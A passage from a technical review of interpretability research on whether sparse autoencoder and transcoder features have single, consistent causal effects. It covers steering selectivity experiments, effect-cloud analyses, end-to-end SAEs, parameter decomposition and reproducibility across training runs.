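where the sum covers only values of *other* concepts, because a feature that raises "science" ought to lower "news". The score has no upper limit. If a feature moves its own value by 2 and all the others by a total of 1, it scores 2. A score of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect.

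The table gives each SAE's mean selectivity, with the best feature's score in brackets. The correlation is between "science" and "positive" in the SAE's training data.

| SAE | Correlation | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
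| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering raised the intended values. But in Gemma-2-2B, the side effects totaled 1.5 to 4 times the intended effect on average, and even the best feature had a larger total effect on other concepts than on its own. High disentanglement therefore did not predict selective steering.

A score of 0.25 can be misleadingly low, because the sum of side effects has many terms. For a "science" feature, it covers the seven values of voice, tense and sentiment, so the average side effect would be 4/7, or 57%, of the intended effect. A feature that moved every value equally would score only 0.14. The formula also tends to count a change in voice twice, once as a gain for "passive" and once as a loss for "active". A "past" feature that raised "past" by 1 and shifted voice by 1, with no other effects, would therefore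 score 0.5. In practice, though, the researchers found measurable effects on many unrelated concepts.

The ReLU scores should also carry less weight than the others, because about half of the features in those SAEs were active at once, compared with less than 3% in the Top-K SAEs and less than 1% in the public SAEs used for comparison. The Top-K scores are probably more representative of the SAEs people use.

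Correlated training data can't be the main cause of the side effects, because their pattern was similar at correlations of 0.1 and 0.9. The method of choosing features doesn't explain them well either. When Mueller and colleagues chose features by their estimated influence on the probes instead of by their activations, the features had larger effects but slightly lower selectivity.

### Effects that add without being selective

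Side effects could also come from interactions, in which one feature changes what another does. To test this, Mueller and colleagues steered two features separately, added up the two changes, and compared the sum with the change from steering both at once. They call two features disjoint if the two results match.

Suppose that steering the "science" feature raises "science" by 2 and "positive" by 1, and that steering the "positive" feature raises "positive" by 3 and "science" by 0.5. If the features are disjoint, steering both raises "science" by 2.5 and "positive" by 4. Neither feature is selective, but their combined effect is predictable from their separate effects.

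The experiments closely matched this pattern. At strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation, the $R^2$ between predicted and actual changes was between 0.98 and 1.00. The simplest explanation is that the later layers respond almost linearly to these features, and that each feature's contribution overlaps with what several probes measure. The effects of two such features, including their side effects, would then add up. Checking that two features don't interact therefore can't show that either of them affects only one concept.

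An $R^2$ of 0.98 is still compatible with interactions about a seventh as large as the typical variation in the effects. Perfect addition is expected for the SSAEs because they work on the same layer the probes read, with nothing nonlinear in between. The test also covered only the log-odds of "science" and "positive".

Features can interact more strongly in generated text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied three features in Qwen3-1.7B, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. The features' decoder directions were nearly perpendicular. Suppressing any one of them left the model's recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength replaced much of the content with placeholder text. The combined change was nearly twice as large, which explains only part of the effect. A strict automatic check flagged placeholder text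 in 7 of 72 answers after joint suppression, compared with 6 of 2,400 after random changes of about the same size.

This doesn't contradict the additive result, because text can change abruptly when logits change gradually. Once the right word is no longer the most probable, the model writes a different one, and the text that follows has to fit it. But an experimenter who tested the three features one at a time would have concluded that recipes didn't depend on them.

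### How much the probes and the strong steering matter

Setting a feature to five times its maximum activation may activate downstream components that normally stay inactive. Selectivity is a ratio, so it would be the same at natural strength if every effect grew in proportion to the activation. The additive results are compatible with proportional growth but don't establish it, because two effects that level off at high strength can also add. Measuring selectivity at the maximum itself, or under ablation, would settle the question, but Mueller and colleagues report it only at five times the maximum.

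The probes are another possible source of error. On ordinary sentences, each probe was nearly perfect on its own concept and at chance on the others, so the probes don't confuse tense with sentiment. But a steered activation vector may be unlike any vector in the probes' training data. A probe can also detect a change that has little effect on which words the model writes. The researchers placed the probes on the last layer to reduce this risk, and their text samples show that the intended effect can reach the output. Without steering, Gemma-2-2B continued "Once upon a time" with a story about a box of pencils. With a "science" feature steered, it wrote about a girl born with a rare genetic disorder. The researchers didn't count side effects in the text, however.

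Some of the side effects may come from the language model rather than the SAE. The grammar makes voice and domain independent, but Gemma-2-2B learned from ordinary text, where scientific writing uses the passive more often than stories do. If the model uses "this is science" to predict passive verbs, then steering the feature *should* make passive sentences more likely. This counts against the feature if the functional definition requires confined effects, but not on the single-variable reading, where it is another consequence of the same variable. The experiment tests only whether effects are confined.

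### Off-target effects in Claude 3 Sonnet

Side effects of this kind had already appeared in a commercial model. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics from Templeton and colleagues' Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, varying the steering factor from −20 to 20. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions was largely preserved between −5 and 5 but fell sharply at more extreme values. The researchers looked for side effects within the narrower range.

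| Feature | Expected effect | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score changes (rose by 10%) | Age bias score rose by 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | More anti-abortion answers (up 50%) | Anti-immigration answers rose by 21.6% |

The immigration feature changed the anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%, less than a fifth of the pro-life feature's effect. Neither the gender feature's effect on age bias nor the pro-life feature's effect on anti-immigration answers would have been easy to predict from the texts that activate the features. The gender feature doesn't necessarily activate in contexts about age bias, and the pro-life feature didn't appear to activate in contexts about immigration.

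The count of these side effects depends on how finely one divides the concepts. Opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often go together in American politics, so the pro-life feature may act as part of a broader variable for conservative views. Another feature, for neutrality and impartiality, reduced bias scores in all nine categories tested. Most of those reductions would be side effects under a strict count, even though they are what the feature's label suggests.

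There is also some evidence that the associations are in the model itself. In preliminary experiments on abortion and immigration, the researchers changed the model's answers by rewording the prompt and found off-target effects comparable to those of feature steering. If plain English instructions about one topic also change answers about the other, a cleaner dictionary wouldn't remove the problem.

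The numbers are imprecise because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question. They steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, so a feature could have changed how the model understood the question. The 29 features are also a tiny share of a dictionary with millions. Still, Anthropic concluded that there is no inherent reason why the contexts that activate a feature should correspond to its effect on the output.

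### The same ablation in many texts

A feature could affect only one concept and still affect it differently in every text. To measure this variation, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* takes texts in which a feature is naturally active, ablates the feature in each, and records the effect vectors, which together form an "effect cloud". Using natural activations avoids the problem of unnaturally strong ones. The runs with and without the feature both use the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector, so the reconstruction error doesn't count as part of the effect.

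They ran this test on three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each feature, they used at most 64 texts and required at least eight with a measurable effect. The main score is the average cosine similarity between the effects in different texts:

$$C_j=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a\neq b}\cos\big(\mathbf{e}_j(c_a),\mathbf{e}_j(c_b)\big)$$

A feature counts as having one consistent direction if $C_j$ is at least 0.80. If $C_j$ is lower, further tests check whether the feature's effects lie along two opposite directions, form a few separate groups, or stay within a small number of dimensions.

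This is a lenient version of the constant-effects reading, because it ignores the size of the effects and allows some variation in direction. Even the French feature in the earlier example passes, because its two effect vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.93.

### Features for facts and features for operations

The researchers expected a feature's consistency to depend on its function, and borrowed terms from programming for two kinds of feature. A value-like feature is tied to a fixed piece of information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A pointer-like feature is tied to an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the text.

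A mask trained on the country task from the RAVEL benchmark identified value-like candidates by selecting the features needed to swap one city's country for another's. It selected 12,900 features from the ReLU SAE, 2,828 from the TopK SAE and 3,654 from a Matryoshka SAE, which learns small and large dictionaries at once. The ReLU figure is a fifth of the dictionary, and it is hard to believe that all of those features store countries, so "value-like" is a loose label, at least for that SAE.

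For the pointer-like candidates, they used four tasks in which the prompt determines the answer:

- **Copying.** A sequence of random words appears twice, and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time.
- **Labelling.** Examples in the prompt link random words to a label, so that "produce" and "smell" might mean "find". The model has to give the right label for a new list containing those words.
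- **Applying a rule.** The prompt states made-up rules such as "every storpist is a stopin", and the model has to complete one.
- **Translation.** The prompt gives a few translated words, and the model has to translate another. This task also requires knowledge from training, so the researchers treat it as a mixture of the two kinds.

A feature qualified if it was active just before the answer in at least 90% of the examples that the model got right, and if this held across different sets of prompts. Only 4 to 78 features qualified for each combination of task and SAE.

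These features affect the model's accuracy. Ablating the nine TopK features for the labelling task together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, whereas ablating nine random features with similar activations left it at 93.6% on average. Ablating the selected features reduced accuracy more than ablating the controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, though the difference was sometimes small, as in copying with the ReLU SAE (95.7% versus 98.3%). Because the researchers ablated each set as a whole, the results don't show that every feature in it was necessary.

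### Few features have one consistent direction

Almost no features in either group had a consistent effect on the logits. The table leaves out value-like features with too few measurable effects.

| Shape of the effect cloud | Pointer-like, all SAEs | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Mostly within a few dimensions | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
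| Opposite directions or separate groups | 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Undefined | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Total | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

The total of 239 counts a feature once for each task in which it qualified. Only 1.3% of the pointer-like features and 0.1% to 1.2% of the value-like features had one consistent direction. The effects of 14% to 36% of value-like features stayed mostly within a few dimensions, compared with about 1% of pointer-like features.

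The researchers suggest that removing a feature for "France" may raise the logits of other countries in one prompt and of other languages in another. Such effects could vary between texts but stay within a small set of related directions.

"Undefined" means that a feature's effects matched none of the patterns, including the diffuse one. These features don't weaken the finding that consistent directions are rare, since they failed the test for a consistent direction too. But they make up two thirds of the pointer-like group and 38% to 62% of each value-like group, so the table shows little about what most effect clouds look like.

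The score may also exaggerate the inconsistency, because it gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight. Suppose that ablating a feature always lowers the logit of the correct answer by 1 and shifts each of the other 256,000 or so tokens by 0.01, up or down at random. The cosine similarity between two such effects is only about

$$\frac{1}{1+256{,}000\times 0.01^2}\approx 0.04$$

even though the feature does the same thing to the only token that matters. Weighting tokens by their probability would show how much of the measured variation affects what the model writes.

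### One role with a different output each time

A diffuse effect cloud doesn't show that a feature has several roles, because a copying feature's effect changes with the word to be copied. In a vocabulary of three words, ablating a perfect copying feature might have the following effects:

| Word to copy | Change in "apple" | Change in "car" | Change in "lamp" |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | −2 | 0 | 0 |
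| car | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| lamp | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The three effect vectors are perpendicular, so $C_j$ is 0, the score you would expect from a feature with no consistent effect. But the feature always lowers by 2 the logit of the word to be copied. A causal model with a single variable for "copy the word that came next last time" predicts every entry in the table.

The selection method makes this pattern likely because it picks features that are active for almost every answer in a task, and any of these features that helps produce the answer must affect a different token each time. A low score for a pointer-like feature is therefore evidence against constant effects, but not against the single-variable reading.

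A diffuse effect cloud isn't evidence for a single role either, because a feature with several unrelated uses would also have one. A researcher could distinguish these cases by stating the role in advance and comparing each effect with what that role predicts. For a copying feature, this means tracking the logits of the word to be copied and the other words in the prompt for each text. The accuracy results come close to such a test, since ablation made the model fail across many different answers. But they apply to sets of features and don't show which wrong answers the model gave.

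Overlap between tasks also hints that some of these features have a general role. The TopK SAE had five features for copying and nine for labelling, and the reported overlap implies that four features were shared. The two tasks have different formats and different random words, so the shared features can't depend on particular words. None of the features from the four tasks appeared among those selected for countries. However, a feature that tracks something as general as "an answer comes next" could produce the same overlap.

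### Consistency in other models

These results come from one layer of one model. Duan (2026) measured consistency in four models with a different intervention in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*. Duan added a feature's decoder direction, at strength 1, to the activation at the last token of Wikipedia extracts. Duan then computed the cosine similarity between the change in the logits and the feature's average change. The score excludes the sign, so opposite effects count as consistent. The ranges below cover groups of 25 to 32 features that Duan expected to steer well or badly.

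| Model | Layers after the steered one | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.80–0.88 |
| GPT-2 Small | 4 | 0.54–0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 0.17–0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0.21–0.22 |

Effects were much less consistent in the two models with more than ten layers after the steered layer. This fits the idea that later layers make effects depend on context, as does the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, where every direction has a constant effect. But the models also differ in size and type of SAE, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of later layers. Steering the same model at several depths would avoid this problem.

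The features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B have a weak shared effect across texts. Their scores are low, but they are above the average similarity of about 0.06 that entirely unrelated effects would have with 256 texts. This baseline is above zero because each effect is itself part of the average.

The small size of the intervention may partly explain the result for Gemma. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average activation vector length of 772 at layer 20 of the chat version of the model. If the length at layer 12 is similar, adding a vector of length 1 changes the activation by about 0.1%, and numerical noise could account for a noticeable part of the measured effect. This explanation fits Llama-3.1-8B less well, because they measured an average length of only 35 for that model.

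Duan also tried to predict, before any steering, which features would have consistent effects and few side effects. The predictions used easily computed statistics, such as how close a feature's decoder direction is to those of other features. They worked for both properties in GPT-2 Small, but only for consistency in Pythia-70M. In Llama-3.1-8B, the features that Duan expected to steer well caused about a quarter fewer changes in later SAE features, relative to the size of their effect on the logits. But their effects were no more consistent across texts than those of the features expected to steer badly, so we can't assume that a feature with fewer side effects does the same thing in every text.

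## Dictionaries trained on effects instead of reconstruction

Features with one consistent effect were rare in the experiments so far. Standard SAEs aren't trained to find them, because their loss only compares activation vectors with their reconstructions. Researchers have therefore tried methods that take the rest of the network into account during training, by matching the model's output, imitating what a layer computes, or decomposing the weights instead of the activations. None of these methods directly rewards a feature for having a single use.

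### Features of the activations and features of the model

Critics of SAEs distinguish features of the activations, which help describe the activation vectors, from features of the model, which the network uses in its computations. They argue that studying each layer's activation vectors in isolation tends to find features of the activations.

Suppose a network takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as unrelated, although every training example lies on a complicated curve in the plane. An SAE could still devote many features to short segments of the curve. Each feature would be active on a well-defined set of inputs, but the network doesn't use the curve in its computation. Real text contains many such regularities, and a network of limited size can use only some of them.

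Even when the network does use a regularity, an SAE may divide it differently. It might cut a curve into 500 equal segments while later layers use 100 directions, spaced coarsely in most places and finely where precision matters. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the SAE needs one active feature for "red circle" but two for "red" plus "circle", so sparsity favours the combined feature regardless of which the network uses. When several colours and several shapes are present at once, separate features can be the sparser option, but that doesn't show that the network uses them either.

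Another example is a layer of ten ReLU neurons whose weighted sum, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}$, approximates $x^2$. Only the direction $\mathbf{w}$ affects the output. As $x$ varies, the activation vector $\mathbf{a}$ traces a bent path, and the path alone doesn't identify $\mathbf{w}$. An SAE would probably find pieces of the path. But the gradient of the output with respect to $\mathbf{a}$ is $\mathbf{w}$ on every input, so a method that used gradients would find the right direction immediately. This would be harder in a large network, where thousands of such circuits may share the same neurons.

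Defenders of SAEs accept many of these examples but draw a milder conclusion. They point out that researchers can intervene on a feature after training to test whether the network uses it. This helps, but an effect on the output doesn't by itself show that the network uses the feature. Ablating a feature for a segment of the unused curve would change $x$ and $y$, and therefore the output, so the experimenter has to check whether the output changes in the *expected* way.

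Defenders also reply that knowing a network represents red circles is useful even if the network handles colour and shape separately. Together, they say, the effects of "red circle" and "red square" show what the network does with red. Critics answer that the same is true of raw neurons, which contain all the information in some form, and that the purpose of a dictionary is to find the right form. The defenders' position is reasonable for detecting a topic. But a claim of functional monosemanticity is about what later layers do, so activations from one layer can't establish it.

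### End-to-end sparse autoencoders

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, kept the SAE but changed what it learns to match. They insert the SAE's output $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ into the network, run the remaining layers, and compare the resulting next-token probabilities $\hat{\mathbf{p}}$ with the original ones $\mathbf{p}$:

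$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}}=D(\mathbf{p},\hat{\mathbf{p}})+\lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The language model's weights stay fixed. Because $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ no longer has to resemble $\mathbf{x}$, the SAE can leave out anything that doesn't affect the output. Separating question marks from exclamation marks also wouldn't lower the loss if every reader treated them alike.

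The drawback is that the SAE can produce the right output by a route the network doesn't normally use. In the earlier three-coordinate network, the output is $y=2h_2+h_3$, and $h_2$ is always zero in normal operation. An SAE trained only on the output could write 0.5 into $h_2$ instead of 1 into $h_3$. The output would be the same, and the sparsity penalty would favour using $h_2$ because it needs a smaller activation.

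To discourage such detours, Braun and colleagues trained another version with an extra penalty on changes to the activation vectors in later layers. The table compares three SAEs with 46,080 entries each, trained on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small and chosen because they preserve the model's predictions about equally well.

| What the SAE learns to match | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in prediction loss |
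|---|---|---|---|
| The activation vector | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard SAE needs about twice as many active features for similar performance, which suggests that it uses many of them to represent details with little effect on the output. Training on the output took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training the standard SAE.

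The SAE trained only on the output seemed to reach that output through different computations in later layers. Its activation vectors there differed much more from the originals than the standard SAE's did, and training it again from a different random start gave quite different features. The extra penalty largely solved both problems.

These features matter more to the output, but each can still have more than one use. For example, a neuron that promotes both Russian and Korean tokens can matter a great deal. The loss also gives no reason to split the earlier example's French feature in two, since a single direction is enough for both of its readers. Braun and colleagues measured interpretability by how well a description of a feature predicted its activations. The SAE with the extra penalty did at least as well as the standard one, but this test doesn't measure whether the features' effects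 are consistent or confined to one concept.

### When the output loss favours merged features

Bricken and colleagues' example of a single on-off neuron, described earlier, suggests that training on the output could even make features *more* polysemantic. With four equally likely inputs, A to D, the prediction loss is about 0.82 if the neuron is on only for A and falls to about 0.69 if it is on for both A and B.

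The merged neuron has the same average squared reconstruction error as a neuron that is on only for A. Suppose each input is a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. When the neuron is on only for A, the best reconstruction of B, C and D is $(0,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, which has a squared error of 2/3 on each. The error on A is 0, so the average over all four inputs is 0.5. When the neuron is on for A and B, the best reconstruction is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0,0)$ for those two and $(0,0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for the others, so the squared error is 0.5 on every input.

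| The neuron is on for | Loss on the output | Squared reconstruction error | Share of inputs on which it is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.5 | 25% |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.5 | 50% |

The two neurons have equal reconstruction loss, so any sparsity penalty favours the neuron for A alone. The merged neuron's output loss is lower by 0.13, so training on that loss favours it unless the penalty for being active is more than about 0.52.

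This applies directly to an end-to-end SAE with only one entry if the original model always predicts the right token with certainty, because matching its output then gives the same losses. With three entries, however, the SAE can use one each for B, C and D and leave all of them off for A, which reproduces the output perfectly with an average of 0.75 active features. A more polysemantic code needs only two entries, one on for B and D and the other for C and D, but it has an average of 1 active feature. The sparsity penalty therefore favours one concept per feature once there are enough entries.

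The pressure to merge should matter most when the dictionary is too small for the concepts that affect the output. It probably wasn't severe in Braun and colleagues' experiment, where the SAEs trained on the output used fewer than half of their entries. But a dictionary for a large model may have far fewer entries than there are concepts to represent.

### Transcoders

A transcoder learns a computation inside the network instead of the final output. It takes the input $\mathbf{h}$ of an MLP, the block of neurons in a transformer layer, and predicts what the block will add to the residual stream:

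$$\mathcal{L}=\Big\|\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{h})-\mathbf{b}_d-\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{h})$$

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) aimed to find connections between features that hold for every input. An experiment on one text might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates an SAE feature after the MLP, but in another text the surname feature might be active without activating the later one. A transcoder replaces the MLP with fixed weights between features, so researchers can separate the constant part of a connection from the part that depends on the text.

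A transcoder's loss accounts for what one MLP computes but not for how later layers use the result. In the example of the unused curve, if the MLP only rotated the plane, the transcoder could still learn segments of the rotated curve. Transcoder features can also have several uses. For instance, the "4 + 5" features that Lindsey and colleagues found supply both final answers and intermediate steps.

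It is also unclear how many transcoder features correspond to anything in the MLP. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many features were near-copies of single neurons, with encoder weights and a decoder direction that both closely matched the same neuron. These features were a minority of each dictionary but accounted for roughly half or more of all activations in the later layers of most models.

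The neuron features also seem to account for most of what the transcoders get right. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to that of the MLP it imitates. The neuron features alone had about the same similarity, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05. When the researchers retrained a transcoder with about 256,000 features from a different random start, only 20,400 features reappeared, and 12,600 of those were neuron features.

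The features that best match the layer's computation resemble the neurons that the dictionary is supposed to improve on, which complicates the idea that dictionaries replace polysemantic neurons with something better. The features may still be somewhat cleaner, since in the layer studied they were typically active about a third as often as the neurons they resemble. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as coherent as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones were less coherent.

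Some of the other features may be useful. In one case, three polysemantic neurons were active on the Russian word for "red", and transcoder features combined neurons to represent "red" more cleanly. The Jacobian also shows only how the layer responds to small changes, so a poor match doesn't prove that ablating a feature would have no sensible effect.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes cross-layer transcoders, which read the input of one MLP and predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs. Each feature therefore has several decoder directions instead of one. In two such transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the features that relied most on cross-layer connections were the least like neurons. They take this as preliminary evidence that the connections don't reflect the original model.

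In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on the final output of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, replacing all four MLPs at once. When each transcoder received the original model's activation vectors during training, the best version raised the prediction loss by only 0.18. But when errors from earlier transcoders could reach later ones, transcoders trained this way raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained with these errors present did badly without them, because they had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes. Good output therefore didn't show that each transcoder had learned what its own MLP does.

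### Splitting weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition splits the network's own weights into components that add up to the originals, instead of replacing parts of the network with a different kind of model. The goal is to find components such that only a few matter on any given input.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes the attribution-based version, which uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. Training pushes the components with the largest contributions to reproduce the output by themselves, and penalises complicated components. A stochastic version, also from 2025, learns to predict which components matter and tests the predictions by ablating random combinations of those it predicts don't matter. Bushnaq and colleagues added an adversary that searches for the most damaging combinations.

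Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads the direction $\mathbf{v}_c$ and writes the direction $\mathbf{u}_c$. A second network gives it a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. During training, the model's output should hardly change when the subcomponent's strength takes any value from $g_c$ to 1. An unimportant subcomponent must therefore be removable in part or in full, alone or with other unimportant ones. This prevents two subcomponents with large, opposite effects from counting as unimportant just because those effects cancel, since removing only one would change the output.

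The requirement also discourages feature splitting. If the method split one mechanism into many specialised copies and treated only one as important at a time, leaving the others on would change the output. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000. The number of features in their transcoders rose almost in proportion to dictionary size.

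Subcomponents can still be polysemantic. In some decompositions, one subcomponent appeared to have two unrelated roles, depending on whether the activation vector pointed along $\mathbf{v}_c$ or in the opposite direction. The basic objective doesn't prevent this, because two mechanisms that never matter on the same token receive the same penalty whether they are merged or separate. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty proportional to $s\log_2(1+s)$, where $s$ is the number of tokens on which a subcomponent matters. This expression grows slightly faster than $s$, so merging two such mechanisms increases the total. For two roles that each matter on 100 tokens, the total is about 1,332 with separate subcomponents and about 1,530 with a merged one. When the penalty was too small, the method tended to find fewer and more polysemantic subcomponents.

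Even with this penalty, the objective doesn't settle how many uses a subcomponent should have. In the earlier French example, the weights into readers A and B are

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

where the columns stand for French and legal text. One possible split is by rows, with a subcomponent for each reader. A's subcomponent matters on all French text and B's only on French legal text, because B is off elsewhere. Another is by columns, with a subcomponent for each concept. The French subcomponent then feeds both readers and matters on all French text, while the legal one matters only on French legal text. Both splits reproduce the output exactly and have the same costs. One gives each reader its own subcomponent, and the other gives a French subcomponent with two uses. Only if the readers were in different weight matrices would the method have to separate them, and a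 later clustering step might join them again.

In the language model, about 205 of roughly 10,000 subcomponents mattered at a typical token. Keeping only these raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the model had reached after about 12% of its training. The inputs on which the subcomponents mattered were about as coherent as those that activated conventional transcoder features, as long as the researchers ignored very low importance values. Features of the transcoders trained on the final output were less coherent.

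The importance values are only partly reliable. After 20 steps, an adversarial search found combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.83, and after 320 steps the divergence was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference that would never matter in practice.

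They also tested whether they could predict the effect of changing a subcomponent that mattered when the model wrote emoticons. They changed the subcomponent's output to promote the letter "o", and the model did use "o" more often in emoticons. This supports their interpretation of one subcomponent, but they chose the example because the model seemed to have only a few subcomponents for emoticons. Fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects.

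### Similar behaviour from different features

If there were one correct set of features, a good method should find it again when training starts from different random values. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by taking each feature from one run, finding the most similar feature in another run, and averaging these cosine similarities:

| What the method learns | Trained on each layer's output | Trained on the final output |
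|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder features | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder features | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Directions that subcomponents read | – | 0.52 |
| Directions that subcomponents write | – | 0.48 |

Before training, subcomponents had a similarity of about 0.13, so all the methods that used the final output found some of the same structure across runs. But both kinds of transcoder became less reproducible when trained on the final output, as did Braun and colleagues' SAEs without the extra penalty. Many sets of features can produce the same output, and the final output provides less information for selecting among them.

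Standard SAEs show a related gap. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors with SAEs trained on 500 million. They use "functional behaviour" to mean how well an SAE preserves the model's predictions and scores on benchmarks, some of which involve interventions. They didn't train SAEs on effects or test whether individual features had one use.

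SAEs trained on 50 million activation vectors preserved the predictions of Gemma-2-2B almost as well as those trained on 500 million, and more data didn't consistently improve benchmark scores. The features were much less alike. Ghosh and colleagues paired each feature with one from the 500-million-vector run and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity between the pair was above 0.7 for both encoder weights and decoder directions. In a BatchTopK SAE, the proportion of shared features rose from 2% with 5 million activation vectors to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. In a ReLU SAE, it rose from 28% to 41% and then 47%.

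The threshold of 0.7 is strict, and many features below it also had a recognisable partner. Matching by encoder weights and by decoder directions gave the same partner for 83% of the features in the BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million vectors. But partners can have different meanings. One pair, with a similarity of about 0.5, matched a feature for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code.

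Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the features converge as the amount of data grows. One condition is that the best dictionary is unique apart from the order of its entries. This condition can fail, as in the French example, where splitting by reader and splitting by concept are equally good. Two training runs could then give different counts of the French component's uses, even if both reproduced the network perfectly.

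Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network must have a single correct decomposition, and they consider faithfulness to the network's computation more important than reproducibility. That seems reasonable for explaining the whole network. A claim that a particular feature has a single use is less secure, because another equally faithful decomposition might not contain that feature. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a feature is reproducible before studying it on its own.
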